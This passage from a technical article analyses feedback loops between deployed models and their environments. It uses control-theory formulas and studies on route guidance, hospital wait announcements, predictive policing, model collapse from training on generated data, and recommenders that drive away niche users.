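| Until settled | 100% | −2.00 |

Data collected soon after deployment mix the old behaviour with the reaction to the new model, and in this example the mixture is close to the equilibrium. Once behaviour has settled, the data contain the full overreaction, and a model fully retrained on them reproduces it.

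Brown and colleagues proposed delayed retraining for populations with memory, but waiting for the population to settle works only if k lies between −1 and 1. An operator who delays retraining as a general precaution, without knowing k, could make a stable loop unstable.

Waiting a limited time before retraining can help when the opposing response is mild. With k = −0.5 and δ = 0.3, retraining every round leaves 17 per cent of the error after three rounds, while retraining once, after the third round, leaves about 1 per cent. The best time to retrain is when the environment has completed a share 1/(1 − k) of its response, which is two thirds for k = −0.5 and one third for k = −2.

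Operators who cannot retrain early, for example because their data arrive once a month, can take smaller steps instead, as in the earlier example with k = −1.5. The fraction of the full step that the model takes then replaces δ in the formula, so taking 30 per cent of the full step at k = −2 again gives a factor of 0.1.

*Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a program that simulated a day's traffic, re-routed a share of the trips to roads that had been faster, and ran the simulation again. Traffic flipped between equivalent routes from one run to the next, even though the program distorted the travel times separately for each re-routed trip, by up to 30 per cent in either direction. When the flipping became obvious, the modellers discarded the latest routes and re-routed a smaller share of trips, a remedy they found by trial and error.

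### Late feedback

Delayed feedback can make even the smooth loop unstable. Suppose that the environment responds at once, so s = kθ, but the model learns from data that are τ (tau) old:

θ'(t) = a[kθ(t − τ) − θ(t)]

At the border between shrinking and growing swings, θ follows a wave of constant size, cos ωt, where ω (omega) sets how fast it cycles. Substituting the wave into the equation gives two conditions:

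cos ωτ = 1/k and ω = a√(k² − 1)

The first condition gives ωτ = arccos(1/k), and dividing by ω gives the critical delay:

τ = arccos(1/k) / (a√(k² − 1))

For k = −2, the delay limit is about 1.21/a. A model with a timescale of one week remains stable with feedback up to 8.5 days old, but its swings grow if the feedback is older. Halving the learning speed doubles the limit to 17 days, but the model then takes longer to follow changes from outside. The limit is 2.06/a for k = −1.5 and 0.36/a for k = −5. If k is between −1 and 0, no delay can make the loop unstable, because each correction causes a smaller one in the opposite direction.

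The formula also gives the length of a cycle. At the critical delay, a cycle lasts three times the delay when k = −2. For other values of k, it lasts between two and four times the delay. The multiple is near two when the response is barely strong enough to oscillate and near four when it is very strong.

*Managing Information in Queues* (Pender, Rand and Wesson, 2016) models customers who choose between two queues using an out-of-date display and tend to join the one shown as shorter. Near balance, the difference between the queue lengths follows the equation above, with a equal to the rate μ at which each customer finishes service and k equal to −λ/2μ, where λ is the arrival rate. With λ = 10 and μ = 1, k is −5 and the critical delay is 0.36 of an average service time. In the paper's numerical runs, the queues evened out at a delay of 0.34 and kept oscillating at 0.4. The oscillations stopped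 growing at a certain size because a queue can receive at most all of the arriving customers. A higher arrival rate makes k more negative and shortens the critical delay.

Hospitals publish waiting times that are already out of date. Pender and colleagues give the example of a Florida hospital whose website, at 4:04 pm, displayed an emergency-room wait measured at 3:44. Many hospitals publish a four-hour moving average, in which the typical observation is two hours old, and Pender and colleagues prove that a moving average can cause oscillation even with no other delay. Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov (2019), in *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, found evidence that patients consider announced waits when choosing an emergency department, which can spread patients more evenly across hospitals. In their numerical experiments, announcements based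 on historical averages could cause oscillation and longer waits if patients were sensitive to waiting. They also report empirical signs of such oscillation in US hospital networks.

The response also gets stronger as more people see an announcement. *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements* analyses more than 1.3 million visits to 17 public emergency departments in Hong Kong. It concludes that making more patients aware of the announcements could eventually cause oscillation that worsens waits, unless the information also becomes more current.

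### How slow control theory says the model should be

Engineers face a similar problem when a controller adjusts a physical system, such as a power grid, while searching for its cheapest steady state. The controller follows a gradient that it computes from live measurements, much as a model learns from live data. Designers often assume that the system settles so fast that they can ignore its dynamics. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, worked out how much slower the controller has to be for this to be safe. Their system settles exponentially whenever the controller holds still, and the full loop converges if the controller's gain, which sets its speed, is below

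γ/(ζL)

The letters γ, ζ (zeta) and L have new meanings here. The proof uses an energy-like measure of the system's distance from rest. γ describes how fast this measure falls, and ζ describes how sensitive it is to the controller's moves. L is an upper limit on how strongly the controller reacts to a change in the system. Hauswirth and colleagues interpret the bound as a small-gain condition, which requires a disturbance to shrink on each trip around the loop.

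In the two-equation loop with negative k, γ is b, ζ is |k| and L is 1, so the bound is a < b/|k|. For k = −2, this requires the model to be less than half as fast as the environment. The bound is far too strict here, since the loop settles at every combination of speeds, as shown above. It depends only on the size of each effect, while the loop is stable because of their signs. Meeting the bound doesn't prevent overshoot either, because the loop with k = −2 overshoots at speed ratios from 0.1 to 9.9 and the bound allows any ratio below one half.

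Hauswirth and colleagues found the limit on gain similarly conservative in two randomly generated systems with 20 state variables and five controls. One became unstable only above 10 times the limit, and the other only above 290 times. At 200 times the limit, the second system still converged, but much more slowly than the idealised version without system dynamics. An operator who speeds up a model step by step may therefore see convergence get worse before the loop becomes unstable. Accelerated gradient descent, a popular way to speed up training, has no safe speed of this kind because its gain keeps growing over time.

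*Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) gives explicit bounds for systems that move in discrete steps, and extends them to noisy updates. Both settings are closer to how operators train models. A slower controller may also respond less well to disturbances, as Bianchi and Dörfler (2024) note in *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation*. They prove that some loops need no timescale separation, under a condition that does not depend on how fast the physical system is.

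None of this supports waiting and then retraining fully. In control theory, a slow controller moves only a little in the time the system takes to respond. An operator who retrains once a year, but goes all the way to the new best fit each time, is not slow in this sense, because the model makes the largest possible move after the environment has fully responded.

### Route guidance

*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) simulates route guidance on two identical roads. Cars arrive at a constant rate, and travel time rises steeply with the number of cars on a road. Drivers tend to choose the road that an app shows as faster, but the app's data are out of date. The simulation starts with slightly more cars on one road. If the delay is short, this difference dies out. Beyond a critical delay, traffic swings between the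 roads by growing amounts until both jam.

The delay formula explains the threshold. One of the simulated arrival rates is about 85 per cent of the two roads' combined capacity. At that rate, the model's equations near balance reduce to the delay equation above with a = 0.31 and k = −1.65, where one unit of time is the time it takes to cross an empty road. The critical delay is 5.5 units, or 3.4 times the actual travel time at that level of traffic. At 97 per cent of capacity, k is −5.6 and the critical delay falls to 2.4 units, or 1.2 times the travel time. A service could therefore work well for years and start to cause oscillation when traffic grows, with no change to its software.

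Krall and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which was to show drivers an average of past conditions. Averaging weakens drivers' reactions but makes the information older, so it reduced capacity when the data were almost current (a delay of 1 unit) and nearly always increased it at a delay of 10 units.

The other remedy was to inform only some of the drivers and let the rest choose at random. On two identical roads, this multiplies k by the share of drivers who are informed. In the example at 85 per cent of capacity, k rises above −1 when fewer than about 61 per cent of drivers use the app, and then no delay can cause growing swings. The researchers also simulated individual cars on a five-by-five grid of streets. Partial information also raised capacity on the grid when the delay was 5 or 15 units, but informing too few drivers lowered it again because random choices overload the central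 streets.

*Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) describes oscillation that occurs without any delay. The app in its model changes its advice as fast as traffic changes. When two parallel highways are congested, each releases cars at its maximum rate however many are waiting. A fuller road then no longer drains faster, so traffic has no tendency of its own to settle. It swings between the highways, and the swings neither shrink nor grow. In free-flowing traffic, fuller roads do drain faster, and the same model settles.

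Slowing every driver's reaction by the same factor would lengthen these cycles without damping them. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose making the reaction rate depend on congestion, so that drivers respond only when travel times are above their resting values. In their simulation of a seven-road network, constant reaction rates led to permanent oscillation, and congestion-dependent rates removed it.

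Other traffic models settle even when routing is immediate. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, prove that their model always converges to the same equilibrium. The recommendations can still do harm, because the network may let through only part of the demand while a queue builds up where trips begin. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) identifies a class of traffic information that keeps two or more parallel roads flowing freely and leads to a single stable equilibrium, even when traffic and route choices change at the same pace. Comparable speeds therefore cause lasting oscillation only when combined with a delay, a large jump at each update or an environment that does not tend to settle on its own.

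### A two-road game with AI agents

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a repeated route-choice game with 50 agents, each a separate call to the same small GPT model. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on the same road, or 60 minutes if the agents split equally between the two roads. Each condition had ten runs of 60 rounds.

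When the agents knew only their own recent trips, 99 per cent changed roads in every round and trips averaged 96 minutes. In one run, road A had 29 agents and road B had 21. All 29 then switched to B, and only 2 of the 21 switched to A. Road A went from 4 agents above an even split to 23 below it, so its deviation was multiplied by almost −6 in a single round. After that the swings could hardly grow, because nearly everyone was already moving together.

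A daily report of both roads' travel times reduced switching to 66 per cent and the average trip to 71 minutes. A tip naming only the less crowded road reduced the average further, to 64 minutes, but adding the travel times to the tip raised it to 80 and made all five runs oscillate. Among simulated agents that followed a standard learning rule, the daily report instead increased switching from 50 to 88 per cent. Whether information stabilises or destabilises traffic therefore depends on how its recipients make decisions, and an operator cannot infer its effect from its accuracy.

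Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an equal split, whether they received the daily report or a tip with a warning that others might follow it. The experiment did not test people without any report, the condition in which the agents oscillated most.

### Telling oscillation from noise and daily cycles

Random choices also produce uneven traffic. In the game of Ezaki and colleagues, the average trip takes 60 minutes plus 160 times the mean squared deviation of a road's share of traffic from one half. If each of 50 agents flipped a coin, the mean squared deviation would be 0.25/50, or 0.005, and trips would average 60.8 minutes. The 96-minute average is far longer than chance would produce.

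Average travel time can also be high without oscillation. When the agents received the tip together with the warning, trips took 95 minutes, almost as long as in the oscillating runs, but only 7 per cent of agents changed roads between rounds. About 96 per cent stayed on one road and avoided the empty one because they expected others to move there. An operator who looked only at average travel time could not tell whether agents were staying on one road or constantly switching.

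Noise can also keep a stable loop swinging forever. In the table on waiting, retraining every three rounds gives a factor of −0.97, so the effect of a single disturbance eventually dies out. If a new random disturbance arrives with each retraining, the swings persist, with a standard deviation about four times that of the disturbances. Persistent swings alone therefore do not show that a loop is unstable. A better sign is whether successive overshoots shrink or grow after one large shock.

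In the grid simulation by Krall and colleagues, random bursts of arrivals can fill a street for a while or start a lasting jam. To account for this, they counted a run as congested only if a street's load passed 100 cars, well above the theoretical free-flow limit of about 16. They ran 100 simulations of 400 time steps each for every combination of traffic and delay.

The length of a feedback cycle depends on the delay, while daily and weekly cycles have a fixed length. In the two-road model of Krall and colleagues, a feedback cycle lasts roughly twice the delay plus a constant. If an operator speeds up the data feed and the cycle gets shorter, feedback is the likely cause, because rush hour would still come every 24 hours. Two competing roads also tend to fill together at rush hour, whereas feedback fills one as the other empties.

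By these standards, the evidence for oscillation on real roads is weak. Bianchin and Pasqualetti compared their model with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California and found it consistent with the observed traffic. But the data cover only one day, Friday, 6 March 2020, and the simulation assumes that cars arrive at a constant rate, whereas real commuter arrivals vary. One day of data is not enough to distinguish a feedback cycle from the ordinary rise and fall of commuter traffic.

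## Drift: reinforcing responses, path dependence and sudden jumps

The swings in the last section came from environments that push back against the model. When the environment follows the model instead, k is positive. If both variables again change in proportion to e^(λt), the two possible rates are

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a + b)² + 4ab(k − 1))]

For positive k, the expression under the root is positive, so λ is real and the loop does not oscillate. If k is below 1, the root is smaller than a + b, so both rates are negative and the loop settles. If k is above 1, the root is larger than a + b, so one rate is positive and deviations grow, whatever the two speeds are.

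### Slowing the loop only buys time

The table shows how long a deviation takes to double when k = 1.2 and the environment's timescale is one week.

| Speed of the model relative to the environment | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 100 times slower | 6.7 years |
| 10 times slower | 39 weeks |
| equal | 7.3 weeks |
| 10 times faster | 3.9 weeks |
| immediate | 3.5 weeks |

Smaller steps, which stopped the growing swings in the last section, only delay the drift here. This also holds for retraining in rounds, because the factor per round is above 1 for every δ. Freezing the model postpones the drift until the next retraining.

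A lasting remedy has to reduce k, for instance by adding outside data. At k = 1.2, it is enough if more than a sixth of the data comes from outside.

Close to the threshold, an operator would struggle to tell a stable loop from an unstable one. If the model and the environment each respond on a timescale of one week, 77 per cent of a disturbance remains after a year when k = 0.99, whereas the disturbance grows by 30 per cent when k = 1.01.

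### When the response exactly matches the model

At k = 1 the model and the environment can rest at any value, as long as they share it. To find where they stop, consider the sum bθ + as. Its rate of change is ab(s − θ) + ab(θ − s), which is zero, so the sum keeps its starting value while θ and s approach each other. Their common end value is therefore

(bθ₀ + as₀)/(a + b)

where θ₀ and s₀ are the starting values. With θ₀ = 0 and s₀ = 1, a model nine times faster than its environment ends at 0.9, and one nine times slower ends at 0.1. The slower side has hardly moved by the time the faster one reaches it, so its starting value prevails.

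Suppose a website values a typical house in some town at $300,000 while such houses sell for $310,000, and buyers and sellers gradually come to accept the site's figure. Both the valuation and the sale price end at $309,000 if the site learns nine times as fast as the market adapts, and at $301,000 if the market adapts nine times as fast as the site learns. In either case the two match exactly, and no one could tell from later data that the price could have been different.

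Now suppose that chance events shift market prices by about $1,000 up or down each week, and that the site and the market both have a timescale of one week. Half of each shift becomes permanent, because the site and the market each move halfway toward the other and nothing returns them to the earlier price. These permanent changes add up to a random walk, which typically takes prices $5,000 from their starting point after 100 weeks and $10,000 after 400.

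The drift doesn't show up in the site's prediction errors. Each gap between the site's predictions and market prices closes within about a week, so the typical error stays near $1,000 however far both have drifted. Detecting the drift requires comparing them with something outside the loop, such as rents or house prices in a town where nobody uses the site.

### How slow change can cause a sudden jump

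Real responses are usually nonlinear, so they can have several separate equilibria. The two-timescale argument relied on the fast process having only one. When there are several, the fast process stays near its current equilibrium while the slow process changes, until that equilibrium disappears.

Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, analyse a model in which this happens. A platform recommends an opinion u to everyone and wants them to reach 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions and the value

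u × exp(−α(u − x)²)

where x is the person's current opinion. The letter α here measures how readily people dismiss recommendations far from their own views. A recommendation that matches someone's opinion leaves it unchanged, while a very distant one pulls it towards neutral.

If everyone holds the same opinion x, it stops changing when x equals the value above. One solution is always x = u, where people fully accept the recommendation. For α = 4, this is the only solution when u is below 0.7835. Above that threshold, there is a second stable opinion at which people mostly ignore the platform. When u is 0.9, this second opinion is 0.05, and an unstable resting point at 0.55 separates the two. A group that starts above 0.55 moves to 0.9, and one that starts below it moves to 0.05. A moderate recommendation of 0.5 would therefore bring a sceptical group to 0.5, while a recommendation of 0.9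 would leave it at 0.05.

Suppose the platform starts at u = 0.9 with a sceptical group and slowly moderates its recommendation. The group's opinion rises from 0.05 to 0.14 by the time u reaches 0.8, and to 0.22 at the threshold. At that point the low resting point merges with the unstable one and both vanish (a fold). The only resting point left is x = u, so the opinion climbs to about 0.78. If the platform then raises u back to 0.9, the opinion rises to 0.9 instead of returning to 0.05.

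The fold is another case of the k = 1 threshold. At that point, a small rise in opinion raises the value people move towards by the same amount, so nothing pulls the group back. There is some warning as u approaches the threshold, because the low opinion rises about as much between u = 0.8 and the threshold as it did over the whole decline from 0.9 to 0.8.

A jump also takes time. If people give neighbours and recommendations equal weight, a group with an opinion of 0.05 needs 26 rounds at u = 0.75 to get past the unstable point at 0.55. If the platform returns u to 0.9 after 20 rounds, the opinion has reached only 0.37, and it falls back to 0.05. Whether a dip in u has a permanent effect therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as its size.

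Grünter and colleagues also prove that tailoring recommendations to stay somewhat ahead of each person's current opinion brings everyone to 1 from any starting point. Someone at 0.05 would first see a recommendation of 0.38. They did not fit the model to data on real users, and tested it only on a simulated network of 20 people who are all equally sensitive to recommendations.

### Predictive policing as an urn

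Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to estimate where crime will occur. Officers patrol the places with high estimates and record what they find, so their patrols produce part of the data for the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this loop as an urn with a red ball for each recorded incident in district A and a black ball for each in district B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which district the only officer patrols. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour, but crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day.

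When both districts have the same crime rate, the expected share of red among new balls equals the share already in the urn. This corresponds to k = 1, since no share is more stable than any other. Unlike house prices in the earlier example, the share eventually settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The final share is random and depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. If it starts with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in two Oakland districts, the final share would be within about 3 points of 62 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, so the historical record would persist almost unchanged even though crime was equal.

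If the crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, and the urn is certain to settle on the second.

This result describes an infinite limit, and approaching it can be extremely slow. Ignoring chance, the number of records in the second district grows as the 1.1th power of the number in the first. If each district starts with 100 records, it would take about 350 years of daily visits by one officer for the second district to reach 60 per cent of the records.

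Real systems discard old records, which speeds this up by keeping the step size from shrinking. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with a 1 per cent chance that each record disappears on any day. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first district and 2.82 in the second, so allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 56.7 per cent to the first. Within 1,000 days, the simulation was sending practically every patrol there. The approximation above gives a share of about 94 per cent by then, or about 70 per cent if the urn keeps every record. The researchers describe their simulation results as similar with and without discarding records.

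### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that removes records in proportion to how often the police visit a district. When the police find a crime, the method draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. If district A gets 90 per cent of patrols, the method keeps 10 per cent of the records from A and 90 per cent of those from district B. New records then arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever the current share of patrols, which reduces the response strength from 1 to 0.

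The filter discards most records when patrols are already concentrated. With equal crime rates, it discards 82 per cent at a 90–10 patrol split and 98 per cent at 99–1, so a runaway loop recovers slowly. An alternative is to keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

The researchers also tested the filter on PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, retraining the program each day on data from the previous 180 days. Without the filter, patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct ratio. When the filter was added, the shares still fluctuated considerably, but around that ratio.

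Reports from residents also weaken the loop, because they come from both districts wherever the officer is. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, suppose reports reflect true crime rates and have the same weight as discoveries by patrols. The paper's formula then gives the second district 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to the correct 52.4 per cent. Even if reports have a weight of only 10 per cent, the district's share levels off at 62 per cent. Ensign and colleagues stress that some error remains, but by these figures a complete runaway happens only if the records come almost entirely from patrols.

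### The dispute over real deployments

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested for racial bias using arrests from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use. If the analysts relied on the same records as the algorithm, the comparison would also miss drift in those records, because it would affect both groups and cancel out. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* adds that a 2015 study of field trials in Los Angeles and Kent had several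 authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

In their own simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found similar feedback under traditional hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to high-crime areas. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over this period, but its bias grew faster and could overtake that of hot-spot policing in a longer simulation. In some cases the loop sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, whereas earlier simulations had found over-policing of minority neighbourhoods. The direction of drift therefore depends on the city's records, and one cannot infer it from the software alone.

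Researchers also disagree about the source of the bias. Chapman and colleagues (2022) simulated PredPol on random crime data and saw hot spots form within 48 days, but none formed when they removed the feedback. They blamed the model's assumptions. Semsar and colleagues reply that the simulation sent police to only ten regions, so limited patrols could have produced the same pattern. They also describe a study of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which found that districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots than their true crime rates justified. Using residents' reports can therefore prevent a runaway loop but still misallocate patrols.

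The urn model omits deterrence, which would reduce crime where police patrol and weaken the reinforcement. It also assigns patrols in proportion to estimated crime, whereas PredPol sends officers to the areas with the highest estimates, which could strengthen the reinforcement. The simulations show that such a loop can drift, but the field evidence does not measure whether patrols drifted in any city.

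### Generative models trained on their own output

A generative model trained only on its own output is an example of k = 1. Its data are centred on what it has already learned and contain no new information about the original distribution. Researchers call the resulting degradation "model collapse".

In the simplest example, one fits a normal distribution to n real measurements, draws n new values from it, fits another normal distribution to those values, and repeats. Sampling error moves the mean a little in a random direction each time, as in the house-price example. It also multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. The variance still tends to shrink over many rounds, because a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves only 99 per cent of the original value. In a typical run with n = 100, the variance halves about every 69 rounds.

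*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance shrinks to zero with probability one, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growing distance to the random walk of the mean rather than to the loss of variance.

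In a typical run, the steps of the walk shrink along with the variance, and the walk stops. For large n, half of all runs end within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean. The average distance still grows without limit because of rare runs in which the variance becomes very large before it shrinks.

Averages can hide the outcome of other loops too. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies an agent that writes to its own memory store. In one set of 220 runs, all but 3.6 per cent ended at one of two extremes, so an average score would describe almost none of the runs.

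In text, rare words and facts disappear first. A word that occurs on average once in every thousand words has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of a thousand words. If it is missing, and the next model learns only from that sample and gives unseen words zero probability, the word cannot return without outside data.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Performance on real text got worse, though only slightly when each generation was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data. Even without that data, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by only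 12.5 to 50 per cent before levelling off, as Schaeffer and colleagues note.

### Accumulated data as a shrinking step size

These experiments mostly replaced old data with new output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all earlier data, including the original real data. Replacement amounts to a step size of 1, so the noise in each batch passes fully into the next model. If the batches are equal in size, accumulation gives batch t a step size of 1/t, as in any average over all past data, so its noise adds only 1/t² as much to the expected squared error.

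Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, the total error under accumulation never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. They also consider a compromise in which each generation discards all old data but produces a larger synthetic data set than the last. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with growing data sets | Accumulate |
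|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Larger data sets slow the growth in error, but only accumulation stops it here. Accumulation meets the 1951 condition that the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so the noise dies away. It keeps the first model's error from growing much but never corrects it, because with k = 1 nothing pulls the model towards the truth.

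Experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave similar results. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test error increased with each generation when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. With accumulated data, error also stayed level in a diffusion model that generates molecular structures. In a model that generates faces, however, error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the images.

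### How much fresh data is enough

Fresh real data restore the pull towards the truth. If a share α (the outside share from the first section) of each new batch is real, the response strength falls from 1 to 1 − α. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive the resulting error for a simplified language model that discards old data. With large batches of constant size, the squared error levels off at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times its initial value, or 5.3 times for 10 per cent real data and 1.3 times for 50 per cent. If the batches keep growing, any constant real share eventually brings the error to zero.

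Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for a model trained on accumulated data to converge to the truth. They assume normal distributions and a model that cannot tell real samples from generated ones. The batch added in round t makes up some fraction of the pool, about 1/t if all batches are the same size. The model converges exactly when this fraction times the share of the batch that is real, summed over all rounds, is infinite. This matches the other condition from 1951, that the step sizes have an infinite sum.

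Any constant share of real data, even 1 per cent, meets the condition. A share that falls like 1/log t also meets it, but one that falls like 1/√t does not. With no fresh data, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

Convergence can still be too slow to matter. When the real share of each batch, α, is less than half, the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2α), where N is the total number of samples. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 10 per cent is real and about 10^15 times as much when 1 per cent is. The error can also rise before it falls, as it did by 25 per cent in one case Turgeman and Tirer calculated with 10 per cent real data. With a million samples and a real share of 5 to 10 per cent, removing the generated data perfectly would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

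They also trained an image model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. When every round included some fresh real data, image quality always stayed better than at the start. But when the share of real data was low, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. They suggest their simple model and training method may be responsible.

Whether such results count as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the literature. Accumulation with 10 per cent real data avoids collapse if the term means error that grows without limit, but not if it means slower improvement as data is added. This helps explain why *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) can cite both guarantees of stability and Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed.

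Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions rely on developers deleting all old data after each generation, which they have little reason to do. They consider the loss of rare material a more realistic danger. Keeping old data protects against that loss but slows adaptation, as it did for the spam filter that weighted all past mail equally.

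## Recommenders that learn faster than their users change

Rare material can also disappear from a system's data because the people who want it stop coming. A recommender may update within minutes of a click, while its users take weeks or months to decide whether to come back. The model is then the fast side and the users the slow side, so the separation theorem applies. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to work out when a recommender drives away its minority users.

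### A classifier and two groups of users

Users and items in the model are either mainstream or niche, and users want only items of their own kind. The recommender therefore has to guess each user's group from the user's features, which it does with a linear classifier. That group then visits slightly more often if the guess was correct and slightly less often if it was wrong.

Let p be the mainstream share of all users, and let m and n be the arrival rates of mainstream and niche users, on a scale from 0 (nobody visits) to 1. The classifier learns by gradient descent on squared error, and the ratio of its step size to that of the arrival rates keeps increasing. The derivation treats the arrival rates as the slower process, although one sentence in the paper calls them the faster one.

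With m and n frozen, the classifier's weights settle at

θ* = A⁻¹[p m μ₁ − (1 − p) n μ₂]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of mainstream and niche users, and the matrix A reflects how large and variable those features are, plus a penalty on large weights. Each group pulls on the weights in proportion to its visits. Substituting θ* for the classifier leaves two equations for the arrival rates:

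m' = p m (2q₁ − 1)

n' = (1 − p) n (2q₂ − 1)

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of mainstream and niche visits that the classifier gets right. A group grows if the classifier is right about it more than half the time, and growth stops when its rate reaches 1.

Whether q₂ exceeds one half depends on two numbers. N is the squared norm (squared length) of μ₂, and C is the inner product of μ₁ and μ₂, which is large when the two groups have similar features. Both are measured after scaling by A⁻¹, which gives less weight to features that vary a lot. Niche users visit more often exactly when

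(1 − p) n N > p m C

The left side is the niche group's own pull on the classifier, and the right side is the pull of mainstream users, which makes the classifier mistake niche users for mainstream ones. If C is negative for all arrival rates, the groups are easy to tell apart and both end at full attendance.

### The threshold for losing niche users

If C is positive, niche arrivals fall once the mainstream share exceeds

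p* = nN/(mC + nN)

With equal arrival rates, N = 1 and C = 0.5, p* is 0.67. If niche users come half as often and the other terms stay the same, p* drops to 0.5. A mainstream share of 60 per cent, which was safe before, is now too large, so departures lead to more departures.

With the same numbers, niche arrivals have a tipping point, which is 0.75 when p = 0.6 and mainstream users are at full attendance. Niche arrivals recover from any level above it and fall to zero from any level below it. A temporary fault that cut niche visits by 30 per cent would drive the group out permanently. At p = 0.25 the tipping point is about 0.17. The tipping point stays above zero while C is positive, so even a large niche group can be lost if its members visit rarely enough.

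The system can end with both groups at full attendance, or with one at full attendance and the other gone. The tipping points between these end states are also resting points, but unstable. These figures hold N and C fixed, but both change with A, which changes as arrivals change. Shashidhar and colleagues therefore add a condition for complete departure that keeps p* from rising again as niche users leave.

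Early growth can mislead an operator. In one example, the mainstream and niche groups are the same size and both start with an arrival rate of 0.5. Since p* is about 0.53 at first, both rates rise. By the time the mainstream rate has reached 0.60 and the niche rate 0.51, p* has fallen below 0.5, and niche users start to leave. Niche visits had been increasing until then, but more slowly than mainstream visits.

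In the baseline simulation, niche users leave even though both groups have the same size and initial arrival rate. Mainstream users have larger average features, which count for more under squared error.

The two groups cannot leave together, because the best-fit classifier would have to be wrong about each of them more than half the time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product C is too small for each group's pull to outweigh the other's. This result no longer holds if users change faster than the classifier learns. Suppose a service launches with a poor classifier and each visit moves a group's arrival rate by 0.01. A group that starts at 0.5 is gone once the classifier has made 50 more wrong guesses than right ones about it. If the classifier needs thousands of visits to learn, it can lose both groups and then have no data to learn from. The service can lose only the niche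 group at any ratio of speeds, but p* doesn't predict when this happens if the classifier learns slowly, because the formula assumes a fully trained classifier.

The model sets a low bar for keeping users, since a listener who gets bad recommendations 49 per cent of the time still visits more and more often. If people expected better, niche users would leave even with a smaller share of mainstream users.

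### A test on a music service

Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with about 410 million interactions from a large commercial music service. They called listeners niche-heavy or popular-heavy if at least 70 per cent of their interactions were with items of that kind, and counted anyone inactive for 30 consecutive days as having left. Close to half of the niche-heavy listeners left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy ones. Those who left also tended to click on items further down the recommendation list, which suggests the service ranked what they wanted too low.

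The rest of the test was a simulation. The researchers derived features for each listener from the logs, split listeners into two groups and estimated each group's size, average features and variability. The estimates met the paper's condition for losing niche users, and the niche group declined as predicted over 100,000 simulated steps.

In the logs, niche listeners left more often, but the continued decline comes from the model's assumption about how people respond to bad recommendations. Niche listeners might also leave because a rival has a better catalogue. To test which explanation is right, the service could improve recommendations for a random half of its niche listeners and see whether fewer of them leave than in the other half.

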